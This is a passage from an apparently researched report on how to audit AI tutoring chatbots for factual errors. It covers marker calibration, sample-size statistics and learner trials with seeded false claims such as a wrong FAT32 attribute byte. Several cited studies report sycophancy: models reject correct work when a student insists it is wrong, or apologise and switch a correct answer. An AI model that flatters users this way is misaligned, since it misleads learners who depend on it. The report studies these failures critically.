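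Current models do well at finding a single error in a typed, step-by-step solution. Apostolakis and colleagues put one error into each of a set of truss solutions and asked models, "Is my work correct?" The models recognised and located the error in 90.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of error. But one type was always in step 1 and the other was nearly always in step 2, so a model could partly guess the location. The researchers also did not ask the models the same neutral question about correct work, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Since some of these models rejected correct work when a student insisted that it was wrong, the instructions to an AI marker should never hint at the expected verdict.

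Researchers often adjust an AI marker until it agrees with people. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) revised its scoring instructions on 100 conversations until the AI's scores matched the researchers' own, and added wording to counter the AI's preference for longer text. Agreement on those 100 conversations doesn't show how well the marker works on others. A team that tunes its marker this way also needs to test it on replies it didn't use for tuning, with enough deliberately added errors to measure how often the marker misses them. A random sample may contain hardly any errors if the chatbot is usually right.

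An AI marker is safest when it is given the reference answer. It then has to compare the chatbot's claim with that answer, and is less likely to repeat a false byte value that it learned from the same web pages as the chatbot. People should check every claim the marker flags and a random sample of those it passes, because checking only the flagged claims can't reveal errors it missed.

### What tutoring benchmarks leave out

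Most ready-made benchmarks for AI tutors can't replace an audit because they mainly measure things other than accuracy. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) scores whether a tutor finds a student's mistake, locates it, avoids giving away the answer, offers guidance, makes the next step clear and takes an encouraging tone. One score covers whether the guidance is "correct and relevant", with the options yes, to some extent and no. A long, helpful reply with one wrong byte could reasonably be scored "yes" or "to some extent".

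*MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of mathematics tutoring from images, adds up six yes-or-no scores, so two replies with the same total can have different faults. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how models respond to students with learning and behavioural difficulties. The best of eleven models met a given criterion in only 55.8% of open-ended cases. Models were better at choosing a suitable strategy from a list than at writing a suitable reply, which is a reason to distrust multiple-choice tests of teaching.

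Two different benchmarks are called TutorBench. The one in *DeepTutor* (2026) gives each simulated learner a profile of topics they know well, partly or not at all, based on university textbooks and research papers. Human reviewers check the facts in the profiles and tasks. This makes the questions reliable, but someone still has to check the facts in the tutor's replies.

*CSTutorBench* (2026) deals more directly with exact details. It tests eleven fairly small models on 17 questions about programming VEX educational robots with graphical blocks. Every model scored at least 94% for using vocabulary that suited the pupils, so a teacher judging by vocabulary alone would have found almost no difference between them. But accuracy about what the blocks do ranged from 41% to 94%, and the weaker models invented functions or misdescribed sensors.

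The truss benchmark has exact answers and tests current models, but Apostolakis and colleagues did not grade the models' explanations, and they recommend grading them in future tests. A response could contain the right step but a false reason for it.

Benchmarks are still useful for deciding which chatbots to audit. A statics teacher could drop the models that often rejected correct work and audit only the others. But someone teaching a course on FAT32 could not tell from any of these scores whether a chatbot teaches 0x20 or 0x4C.

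## How much testing is enough, and how should learners be tested?

If an audit team checks 300 independent claims from a chatbot's lessons and finds no errors, the chatbot may still get nearly one claim in a hundred wrong. If its error rate were exactly 1%, the chance that all 300 claims were right would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

### What a clean audit can rule out

If *n* independent checks find no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug regulators also rely on it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when nobody in a drug trial of *n* people has had a particular side effect, the risk could still be as high as 3/*n*.

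| Independent checks, all correct | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule applies separately to each kind of claim. Only 40 of the 400 claims in the last section's example audit were exact details, such as byte values. Even if all 40 had been right, the error rate for exact details could have been as high as 7.5% (3 / 40).

If a team finds one error, the 3 becomes 4.7, and if it finds two, the 3 becomes 6.3. A team that finds one error in 300 claims can therefore rule out only error rates above 4.7/300, or about 1.6%.

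### Five errors in 3,617 messages

A confidence interval gives the range of error rates reasonably compatible with a test result. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial of Google's LearnLM, tutors found five factual errors in the 3,617 messages the model drafted, or 0.14%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.04% to 0.32%, or from about one message in 2,200 to one in 310.

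The upper limit is seven times the lower one, even after thousands of messages, because the team found only five errors. When errors are rare, relative precision depends mainly on the number of errors found.

The interval also accounts only for chance, not for errors that nobody looked for, and the tutors searched only the drafts they had edited or rewritten. It assumes that the messages were independent, although several messages in one tutoring session usually concern the same problem.

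### Forty claims from one lesson

Claims from the same lesson tend to be right or wrong together. A chatbot that confuses FAT32 with exFAT may get a dozen offsets wrong in one reply, while a lesson on a well-documented format may contain no errors. So after 39 claims in a lesson have proved correct, checking a 40th adds less information than checking the first claim of a new lesson.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients from the same clinic. They measure it with the intra-cluster correlation. For an audit, this is 0 if claims within a lesson are no more alike than claims from different lessons, and 1 if every lesson is either entirely right or entirely wrong. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the standard correction, which in an audit becomes:

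design effect = 1 + (claims per lesson − 1) × correlation

Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would be equally informative. Suppose a team checks 40 claims in each of 100 lessons, and the correlation between claims in the same lesson is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, so the 4,000 claims are as informative as about 1,360 independent ones.

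| Correlation within a lesson | 4,000 claims count as | Highest likely error rate if all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.05 | 1,360 | 0.22% |
| 0.2 | 455 | 0.66% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

In the last row, the team has in effect checked only 100 lessons. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the equivalent for patients, where measuring more than one person in a practice would have no advantage if everyone in it were identical.

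The 0.05 is only an illustration, and real errors can cluster more tightly. In the statistics feedback from Munich, two of the 38 exam tasks accounted for more than a third of the faulty comments. Herklotz and colleagues' counts imply a correlation of very roughly 0.15 between comments on the same task. With about 63 comments per task, the design effect is about 10, so their 2,389 comments are about as informative as 230 independent ones. Claims in a lesson are probably less alike than 63 comments on one exam question, but nobody seems to have measured this.

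A team can estimate the correlation from its own results if it finds enough errors. If it finds none, it has to assume a value, and it is safer to assume one that is too high.

### New questions or repeated ones?

Asking each question several times shows whether the chatbot answers consistently, but it doesn't replace asking new questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to adjust the margin of error when test questions come in related groups. *GYROval* (2026) treats repeated answers to the same question as related too, and recommends averaging them before calculating the margin of error, so that each question counts once. It also cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for methods that adjust for grouping, so an audit of ten lessons has too few, however long the lessons are.

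NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of questions that the test represents, which is harder to estimate precisely because a different selection of questions could have given a different score.

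Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 20 mechanics questions 100 times each, and 76% of its answers were right. That figure is accurate to within about one percentage point for those 20 questions, but it is much less precise as an estimate for similar ones. If the 20 are a random sample of similar mechanics questions, a rough 95% interval for the wider set runs from 58% to 94%. The interval is wide because most of the questions had scores near 0 or 100%, so a few more of either kind would have changed the average. Treating the 2,000 replies as independent would give an interval of 74% to 78%, which is too wide for the 20 questions tested and much too narrow for the wider set.

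Learners will ask questions that the auditors did not think of, so a teacher needs to know how accurate the chatbot is on questions that were not tested. A team with limited marking time should therefore spend most of it on new questions and repeat only enough of them to see how much the replies vary.

### From wrong claims to unnoticed errors

An error rate becomes more useful when the team combines it with the share of errors that learners miss:

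unnoticed errors per lesson = claims per lesson × share of claims wrong × miss rate

Suppose a lesson contains 40 claims, 0.5% of them are wrong, and learners miss 85% of the errors. The expected number of unnoticed errors is 40 × 0.005 × 0.85 = 0.17 per lesson, or 3.4 over a course of 20 lessons. If errors occur independently, the chance that a lesson contains at least one unnoticed error is 1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.85)^40, or about 16%.

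These inputs are illustrative, not measurements of any current chatbot. The 40 claims and the 0.5% are assumptions, and the 85% is the share of seeded errors that learners in the statistics experiment did not report. With the higher of the two earlier estimates of how many they noticed, 44%, the miss rate would be 56%. Other inputs change the total a great deal:

| Share of claims wrong | Miss rate | Unnoticed errors per lesson | Over 20 lessons |
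|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 0.68 | 13.6 |
| 0.5% | 85% | 0.17 | 3.4 |
| 0.5% | 56% | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 85% | 0.03 | 0.7 |

The 16% assumes that errors are independent of one another, but the expected total of 3.4 does not. If unnoticed errors cluster within lessons with a correlation of 0.05, the share of affected lessons would be about 9% under a standard model of clustering (the beta-binomial). Those lessons would average nearly two unnoticed errors each.

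Both figures are valid only if the miss rate applies to errors the chatbot really makes. When web pages disagree about a topic, the chatbot may make errors that are also hard for learners to catch by checking. Learners will then miss more of its errors than a test with easier seeded errors would suggest.

### Some errors count for more

Adding up unnoticed errors treats a misspelt command and a false byte value as equals. A team can give each level on the last section's severity scale a weight and multiply the expected errors by it. In this example, the total error rate is still 0.5%:

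| Severity | Share of claims wrong | Unnoticed per lesson | Weight | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30% | 0.102 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.15% | 0.051 | 5 | 0.26 |
| High | 0.05% | 0.017 | 50 | 0.85 |
| All | 0.50% | 0.170 | | 1.21 |

High-severity errors make up 10% of all errors but 70% of the weighted harm. Over 20 lessons, the chance of at least one unnoticed high-severity error is about 29%, again assuming independence. The table also applies the 85% miss rate at every severity level, which is probably wrong, because a learner will notice a misspelt command as soon as it fails to run.

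The weights must come from judgement rather than calculation, because they express how many small nuisances would be as bad as one destroyed disk. A forensics teacher and a hobbyist could reasonably disagree about that. The teacher should set the weights before seeing any results, since it is easy to find weights afterwards that make a favourite chatbot look safe.

### Working back to a sample size

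A team can use the same formula to work out how much testing it needs. Suppose a teacher will accept an average of one unnoticed error in a course of 20 lessons and 800 claims. With an 85% miss rate, the error rate must be at most 1 / (800 × 0.85), or about 0.15%. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 2,040 independent claims, all correct. With a design effect of 2.95, the requirement rises to about 6,000 claims, or 150 lessons, without an error.

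Even a fairly good chatbot would usually fail such an audit. If its true error rate were 0.1%, which meets the teacher's standard, 6,000 claims would contain about six errors. The team would then need a larger sample to show that the rate was below 0.15%.

Rare, severe errors are even harder to test for. Showing that fewer than 0.05% of claims contain a high-severity error would require checking 6,000 independent claims and finding no such error, or about 440 lessons at the same design effect. Few teachers have time for that, and it is usually quicker to list the claims in a course that could lead learners to destroy data or evidence if wrong, then check each one against a specification.

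### A trial with real novices

An audit can't measure the miss rate or show what learners can do afterwards, so the team also needs a trial with learners. For a course on FAT32, it could randomly assign novices to three groups:

- The first studies from ordinary materials, such as a textbook and the official specification.
- The second studies the same topics with the chatbot.
- The third uses the same chatbot with seeded errors in some of its replies.

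The difference between the first two groups shows the chatbot's overall effect compared with the usual way of learning, including the effects of its natural errors and any temptation to copy answers. Comparing the two chatbot groups shows what the extra errors do, because nothing else differs. If the study had only one chatbot group and the team seeded errors into it, a poor result could come from those errors or from the chatbot itself. To insert errors reliably, the team will probably have to build its own chat page on top of the model, and both chatbot groups should use that page.

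Random assignment is essential because people who choose to use a chatbot differ from those who don't. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less. But keen pupils may practise more and also do better on tests, so the study can't show that the tutor caused the higher scores.

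The participants must also be novices in the subject. Second-year computing students may already know what an attribute byte is, and would miss fewer errors than the people the course is for. A short test beforehand can identify students with this knowledge. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates instead learned about an unfamiliar topic, in person and under supervision. This setting also makes it hard for the group without AI to use a chatbot on their phones. The participants wrote an essay with or without AI, so a technical trial could copy the setting but would need a different task.

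### Measuring what learners notice

The instructions should not tell participants to look for errors, because a learner at home gets no such warning. A button for reporting problems is acceptable if it is no more noticeable than those in ordinary chatbots.

Reports alone will understate what people notice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) planted faults in a chatbot's replies and compared two groups, one of which used a chatbot that asked clarifying questions before it answered:

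| Response to a faulty reply | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Named the fault when requesting changes | 38% | 30% |
| Said they had noticed that fault | 50% | 40% |
| Noticed it or suspected something was wrong | 73% | 63% |

The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, but within each group the figure roughly doubled depending on what the researchers counted. A learner trial should therefore record the errors participants report during the lessons and separately ask whether they noticed any. That question should come after all the tests, because asking it reveals that there were errors to find.

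An error's position can also affect whether learners notice it. In the group whose chatbot asked clarifying questions, participants named 23% of the errors next to one of those questions and 37% of the others, possibly because a question makes the chatbot seem to have taken care over that point. The team should spread its seeded errors across different parts of the lessons so that the result does not depend on a few unusually well-hidden ones. It should also record the false alarm rate.

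### A memory stick two weeks later

Learners should take the main test without the chatbot, at least a week or two after the lessons, and it should use a real artefact rather than a quiz. In the FAT32 course, each participant could get a copy of a memory stick and have an hour to list the ordinary files, find a deleted one and recover it. The team knows what is on the stick, so it can score the answers exactly.

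Some tasks should reveal which belief a learner holds. If the seeded lesson said that ordinary files have the attribute byte 0x4C, the test could ask the learner to filter the folder for ordinary files by their attribute byte. A learner who writes 0x4C has almost certainly learned the false value, since one who had forgotten the lesson could write anything. People in the other groups have no particular reason to choose 0x4C, so comparing how often each group writes it also shows whether the value came from the lesson.

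The delay raises an ethical problem, because participants keep the false beliefs until the test is over. The team should choose errors that can't hurt anyone in the meantime and exclude people who will soon use the skill at work. An ethics committee needs to see the full list of errors, even if the consent form tells participants only that the researchers will explain some details at the end.

Afterwards, the team must correct every seeded error for every participant who saw it. One email is not enough, because people in the experiment by Butler and colleagues returned to some of their old errors a week after seeing the right answers. It is better to show each false statement beside the correct one, have the participant use the correct value in a short exercise, and repeat the exercise a week later. The team should also look through the saved conversations of both chatbot groups and correct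 any natural errors it finds.

### How many learners?

By a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares the average scores of two groups needs about 16/*d*² people per group, where *d* is the difference the team wants to detect, in standard deviations. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of finding a real difference of *d*. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group, and detecting a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 256.

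Assigning whole classes is easier than assigning individuals, but classmates share a teacher and a timetable, so the design effect applies again. With 25 students in a class and a correlation of 0.1 within classes, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, which raises the required sample from 64 people to about 218.

The team should also write down its main outcome in advance and allow for a result in either direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the popular term "uplift" as its main label for the effect of AI access on people's performance, because the term implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

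### When almost nobody finishes the task

A well-run trial can still reveal little if the task is too hard. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet only on a set of tasks that together made up a complex laboratory procedure. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

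Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet only, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups were nearly equal in size, and the percentages correspond to about four people and five, so one more success in the language-model group would have removed most of the gap. This result can't rule out a benefit or a harm of several percentage points.

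A team testing a chatbot's FAT32 lessons can reduce the risk of setting a task that is too hard or too easy by trying it on a few novices first. If none of them can recover the deleted file, the team can make the task easier. If all of them can, the task is too easy to show a difference between the groups. Separate marks for finding the directory entry, reading the starting cluster and extracting the contents also give more information than a single pass or fail.

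### AI-simulated students

Recruiting a few hundred novices and testing them twice takes months, so some researchers replace them with language models that act as students. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) notes that simulated students allow controlled studies of tutoring without the cost of human participants. They could be useful for rehearsing a trial, for example to find a broken chat page or unclear instructions, but they are a weak substitute for novices for measuring which errors people miss.

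Language models have difficulty simulating novices because they can't set aside what they learned in training. A model that plays a beginner in disk forensics has still been trained on hundreds of pages about FAT32. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a "competence paradox", in which a capable model instructed to act as a partly knowledgeable learner writes fluent but unreliable student text, because its trained habits of reasoning and helpfulness override the instructions. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that models instructed to simulate the difficulties of students at particular levels still did well on the tasks.

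*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) cites a study of second-language reading in which prompts could lower a model's scores but did not reliably reproduce learners' patterns of error. A simulated student may therefore miss as many errors as a real student but not the same ones.

A real beginner who believes that 0x20 is always a space will make the same mistake in several exercises and may resist correction. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a simulated student's errors can instead be superficial departures from expert reasoning, with no stable misconception behind them. *StudentSim* cites interviews in which teachers who had tutored simulated students described them as too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

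Some methods simulate students better than simply telling a chatbot to act like a beginner. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* cites work that made simulations considerably more accurate by building each student from records of a learner's earlier work. But a new course on FAT32 has no such records, and simulating how learners respond to a false byte value requires data on how real learners respond to one. A simulated student may also accept 0x4C because it shares the chatbot's mistakes, in which case the result would not show whether novices would accept it.

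### Lower grades with a tutor that few students used

A chatbot that makes very few errors can still teach poorly, so a trial should measure what learners can do at the end. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, report a trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half of the 30 to add an AI assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

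Among sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses, the loss was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. In the same-course sections, recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated grade loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

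A fall in grades does not by itself show that factual errors were the cause. In this trial, only about 15% of students with access to the assistant ever used it, so most can't have read any errors from it. About 40% of the users had just one session. For the users to account for the whole average loss of 0.29 standard deviations, their grades would have had to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 / 0.15), enough to take an average student below about 97% of the class.

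Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that large effects from a tool so few people used lack face validity and that one could reasonably dismiss them. He also objects to calling the assistant a tutor. Only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer, and the others left it set to give answers directly. Students' requests are consistent with his objection. About 74% sought information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

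Bartanen's criticism is strong, but the grades could have fallen for reasons other than use of the assistant. Instructors may have taught differently once they had it, or students may have turned to other AI tools, which they could use throughout the trial. The drop could also be due to chance. The researchers assigned instructors rather than students to groups, with about 79 students per instructor. If the correlation between students of the same instructor were 0.05, the 2,379 students would provide only as much information as about 480 independent students, and two or three unusually strict graders in one group could greatly affect the result.

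In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, said there were no clear findings, and the university is holding off on offering the assistant more widely.

Low use is common enough that any learner trial should plan for it. *Access is Not Enough* reports two randomised trials in which elementary-school pupils were given an AI literacy platform to use either alone or with a tutor to keep them engaged. Nearly half of the pupils working alone never used it, despite having dedicated time for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. A trial that records only who had access would count all these pupils as AI-taught.

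The team should therefore log how long each learner used the chatbot and which replies they saw. The main comparison should still count all learners in their randomly assigned groups, because dropping those who never opened the chatbot would skew the chatbot group towards keen learners. The logs can show whether a learner who wrote 0x4C in the final test had seen the reply that contained it.

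## Which safeguards help?

How many false beliefs a learner picks up depends on how many claims a lesson makes, how many are wrong and how many of the errors the learner misses. Shorter answers contain fewer claims, documents and code prevent some errors, and warnings or links should help the learner notice the rest. Researchers have tested several of these measures, though often on people answering trivia questions or paid to check facts.

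### Shorter answers and constant doubt

After the experiment in which learners reported only about 15% of a statistics chatbot's errors, Li and colleagues tested two changes to a chatbot's style, again with learners. One made the replies less wordy, and the other made the chatbot express uncertainty in every reply.

Shorter replies helped learners detect logical fallacies. A reader can find a fallacy by noticing that the conclusion doesn't follow, which is easier with less text to keep in mind. But a learner needs another source to catch a wrong byte value, because nothing else in the reply contradicts it, and the shorter replies did not lead learners to use other sources more.

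When the chatbot always sounded unsure, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Learners can't tell which answers are wrong if the chatbot expresses doubt about all of them. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal has to be more credible, and that learners who turn away from the chatbot need something else to keep them working.

A chatbot's expressions of doubt would be more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a chatbot hedges on 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. A learner who checked only the 61 hedged answers (12 wrong and 49 right) would find 12 of the 20 errors. Chatbots' wording may not be that informative. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) analysed five commercial models and found that the conversation and the subject heavily influenced how they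 expressed uncertainty. A confident tone about byte offsets may therefore reflect the subject more than the quality of the answer.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also have learning modes. A chatbot that gives hints instead of answers can reduce copying, as GPT Tutor did in the Turkish trial, but it can still give a false hint. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* examined 9,490 chats and found that students in real use often bypass a tutor's guidance. Hints are also a poor fit when a student only needs to look something up, such as the meaning of a bit in FAT32. Liu and colleagues count it as a failure when a chatbot asks Socratic questions about a definition the student could look up.

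### Warnings that the chatbot can be wrong

A warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is easy to add. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a similar warning in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised simultaneous equations with a computer tutor in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. All of them saw a pop-up three times asking them to read Maddox's messages carefully. For one group, the pop-up included a warning that Maddox could make mistakes.

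The warned pupils asked for about 45% more hints per step than the others (1.09 versus 0.75). The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the researchers report no results on learning.

Maddox never made a mistake because the researchers had written all the hints in advance, so the experiment can't show whether a warning helps anyone detect an error. The extra requests are also hard to interpret. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have questioned the hints or become more aware of their own uncertainty, but in either case they took their doubts back to Maddox. A learner who did the same with a chatbot would be checking an error with the chatbot that made it.

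*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested warnings on a chatbot that misled students, although the researchers had not intended it to. In a Canadian university's database course, 199 students answered a difficult question about locking, which stops two users from changing the same data at once. They then revised their answers with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For some students, chosen at random, each of the tutor's replies ended with a reminder to check it.

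The tutor often explained the question badly. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising their answers after consulting it, while their confidence in those answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the reminders still lost 0.05 marks on average, compared with 0.14 for the others, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

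Bo and colleagues recommend such reminders as a low-effort measure but think the effect may wear off. Some of their students wanted citations to the textbook or course material instead. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". A general warning doesn't show learners which sentences to check, and they still have to do the checking themselves.

### A teacher who reads every message

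The most thorough safeguard is to have a teacher approve each message before the learner sees it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial of this arrangement in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, were practising mathematics on the online platform Eedi. Pupils were randomly assigned to receive either a prepared hint or a chat when they got a question wrong. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, Google's LearnLM drafted them, and a tutor approved, edited or replaced each one.

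The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove or replace an emoji. They rarely intervened to correct facts. The most common reason for an edit was pacing (44.3%), often because LearnLM kept questioning a pupil who had lost patience, and 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone.

The tutors later reviewed the 926 drafts they had changed and found the five factual errors mentioned earlier, but nothing harmful. This review excluded drafts they had approved unchanged, but the true error rate would reach 1% only if those drafts contained about 31 more errors. Qualified teachers reading short messages about school mathematics seem unlikely to have approved that many errors while changing the drafts that contained the other five.

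Of the pupils who chatted with the supervised LearnLM, 93.0% got the question right on their next try, compared with 91.2% after a human tutor and 65.4% after a prepared hint. On the first question of the next topic, 66.2% of the LearnLM group answered correctly, compared with 60.7% of those helped by a human tutor and 56.2% of those given a hint. LearnLM's 5.5-percentage-point lead over human tutors on that question is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4.

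A general-purpose chatbot teaching someone about FAT32 has a much harder task than LearnLM had. Eedi gave LearnLM the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so LearnLM did not have to diagnose the mistake. It only had to write short messages about standard topics, each with few claims that could be wrong. Google had also trained it specifically for teaching. No pupil used it without a tutor's supervision, so the trial can't show how pupils would have fared with LearnLM alone.

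*Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) describes a setting closer to studying alone, in which no tutor approved the chatbot's replies. Children solved tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks, while they talked to Gemini and showed it their screens. The researchers coded 1,170 items from the classroom sessions. Gemini recognised a child's mistake, at least vaguely, in 184 items and overlooked a mistake in 371, about two thirds of the items that contained one. In one reply, it said that some blocks were nested correctly when they were not. In another 48 items, it diagnosed a mistake that did not exist.

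These figures can't be compared directly with LearnLM's five errors, because Gemini had to work out what was happening on a screen, and overlooking a child's mistake is different from stating a false fact. But a learner at home who shows a chatbot a screenshot of a disk editor is in the same position as the Scratch children.

### Help from an AI in judging answers

Few learners have a tutor to read every message, but anyone can ask an AI to help check an answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions about matters such as facts, reasoning and whether an AI's plan was unsafe. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and with short reasons. Others worked through a question that Gemini had split into parts, many with suggested answers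 filled in.

The researchers took the most common answer among three raters and compared the results with how each model had done on the same questions by itself:

| Kind of help | Model wrong: raters right without help | Model wrong: raters right with help | Model right: change with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Question split up by Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

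Raters with help corrected far fewer of the models' errors. This drop does not show in their overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's and 64.5% with Gemini's. The more reliable the AI, the harder the drop is to see in overall accuracy. If the changes in the first row also applied to an AI that was right 98% of the time, overall accuracy would rise by about seven points, even though people would catch fewer of the remaining errors.

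Including the right answer among the options did not help raters much. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups other than the help may explain part of the drop. The raters also weren't trying to learn anything. Still, learners who ask an AI "is this right?" face the same influence, and they usually know too little about the subject to resist it.

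Shoufan and Esmaeil point out another drawback of asking a chatbot to correct itself. When it replies "you're right, I apologize" and changes its answer, it creates an illusion of learning and correction. A learner who objects to the correct answer, 0x20, may get the same apology, so the new answer needs as much checking as the old one.

### Quotations without a verdict

AI can help more by finding evidence than by giving its opinion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its output. The main results cover the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

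People who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided people when the fact-checker's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%). When it was wrong, they did no worse (64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance). People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the verdict was right (about 85%), but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference.

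A quotation leaves the reader to decide whether it supports the sentence, which is probably why it misled people less. Using one also takes some skill, and the value of quotations changed as people gained it. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after the raters had practised, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer helped on the difficult ones.

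Most chatbots provide links rather than quotations, and a link helps only if somebody follows it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people yes-or-no style questions with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, three links or both:

| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
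|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Without an explanation, links cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points. But learners need the explanation, so the last row matters more to them. Adding links to an explanation reduced agreement by only about six points, from 82.8% to 76.9%. The researchers found that all the links led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one.

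Kim and colleagues also noticed that people can check an explanation for contradictions without needing a link. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This fits the finding that shorter replies make faulty logic easier to see. It also means that people are most likely to accept consistent errors, such as a chatbot using 0x4C throughout a lesson.

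### Code that runs and still misleads

Running code prevents arithmetic slips, but the chatbot still has to write the right program and describe the result correctly. Law, Li and colleagues built their test in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) around mistakes of both kinds. In one, a program correctly calculates that a shop's website had 1,844 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, but the chatbot reports "over 2,000 times". In another, the chatbot says that 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70 came from email, but the program never selected that age group, so the figure covers visits by people of all ages.

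A disk lesson can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a folder holds three files, and each has a long name that takes up one extra directory entry. A program that counts every entry will correctly find six and show no error message, but a chatbot that reports six files will be wrong.

Law and colleagues tested whether people would notice such mistakes. Ninety people whose work involved data analysis rated ten statements, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements. Another also saw the Python code and its output. The third saw a panel that linked each figure to the steps behind it, in plain words and charts.

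| What people saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Linked steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

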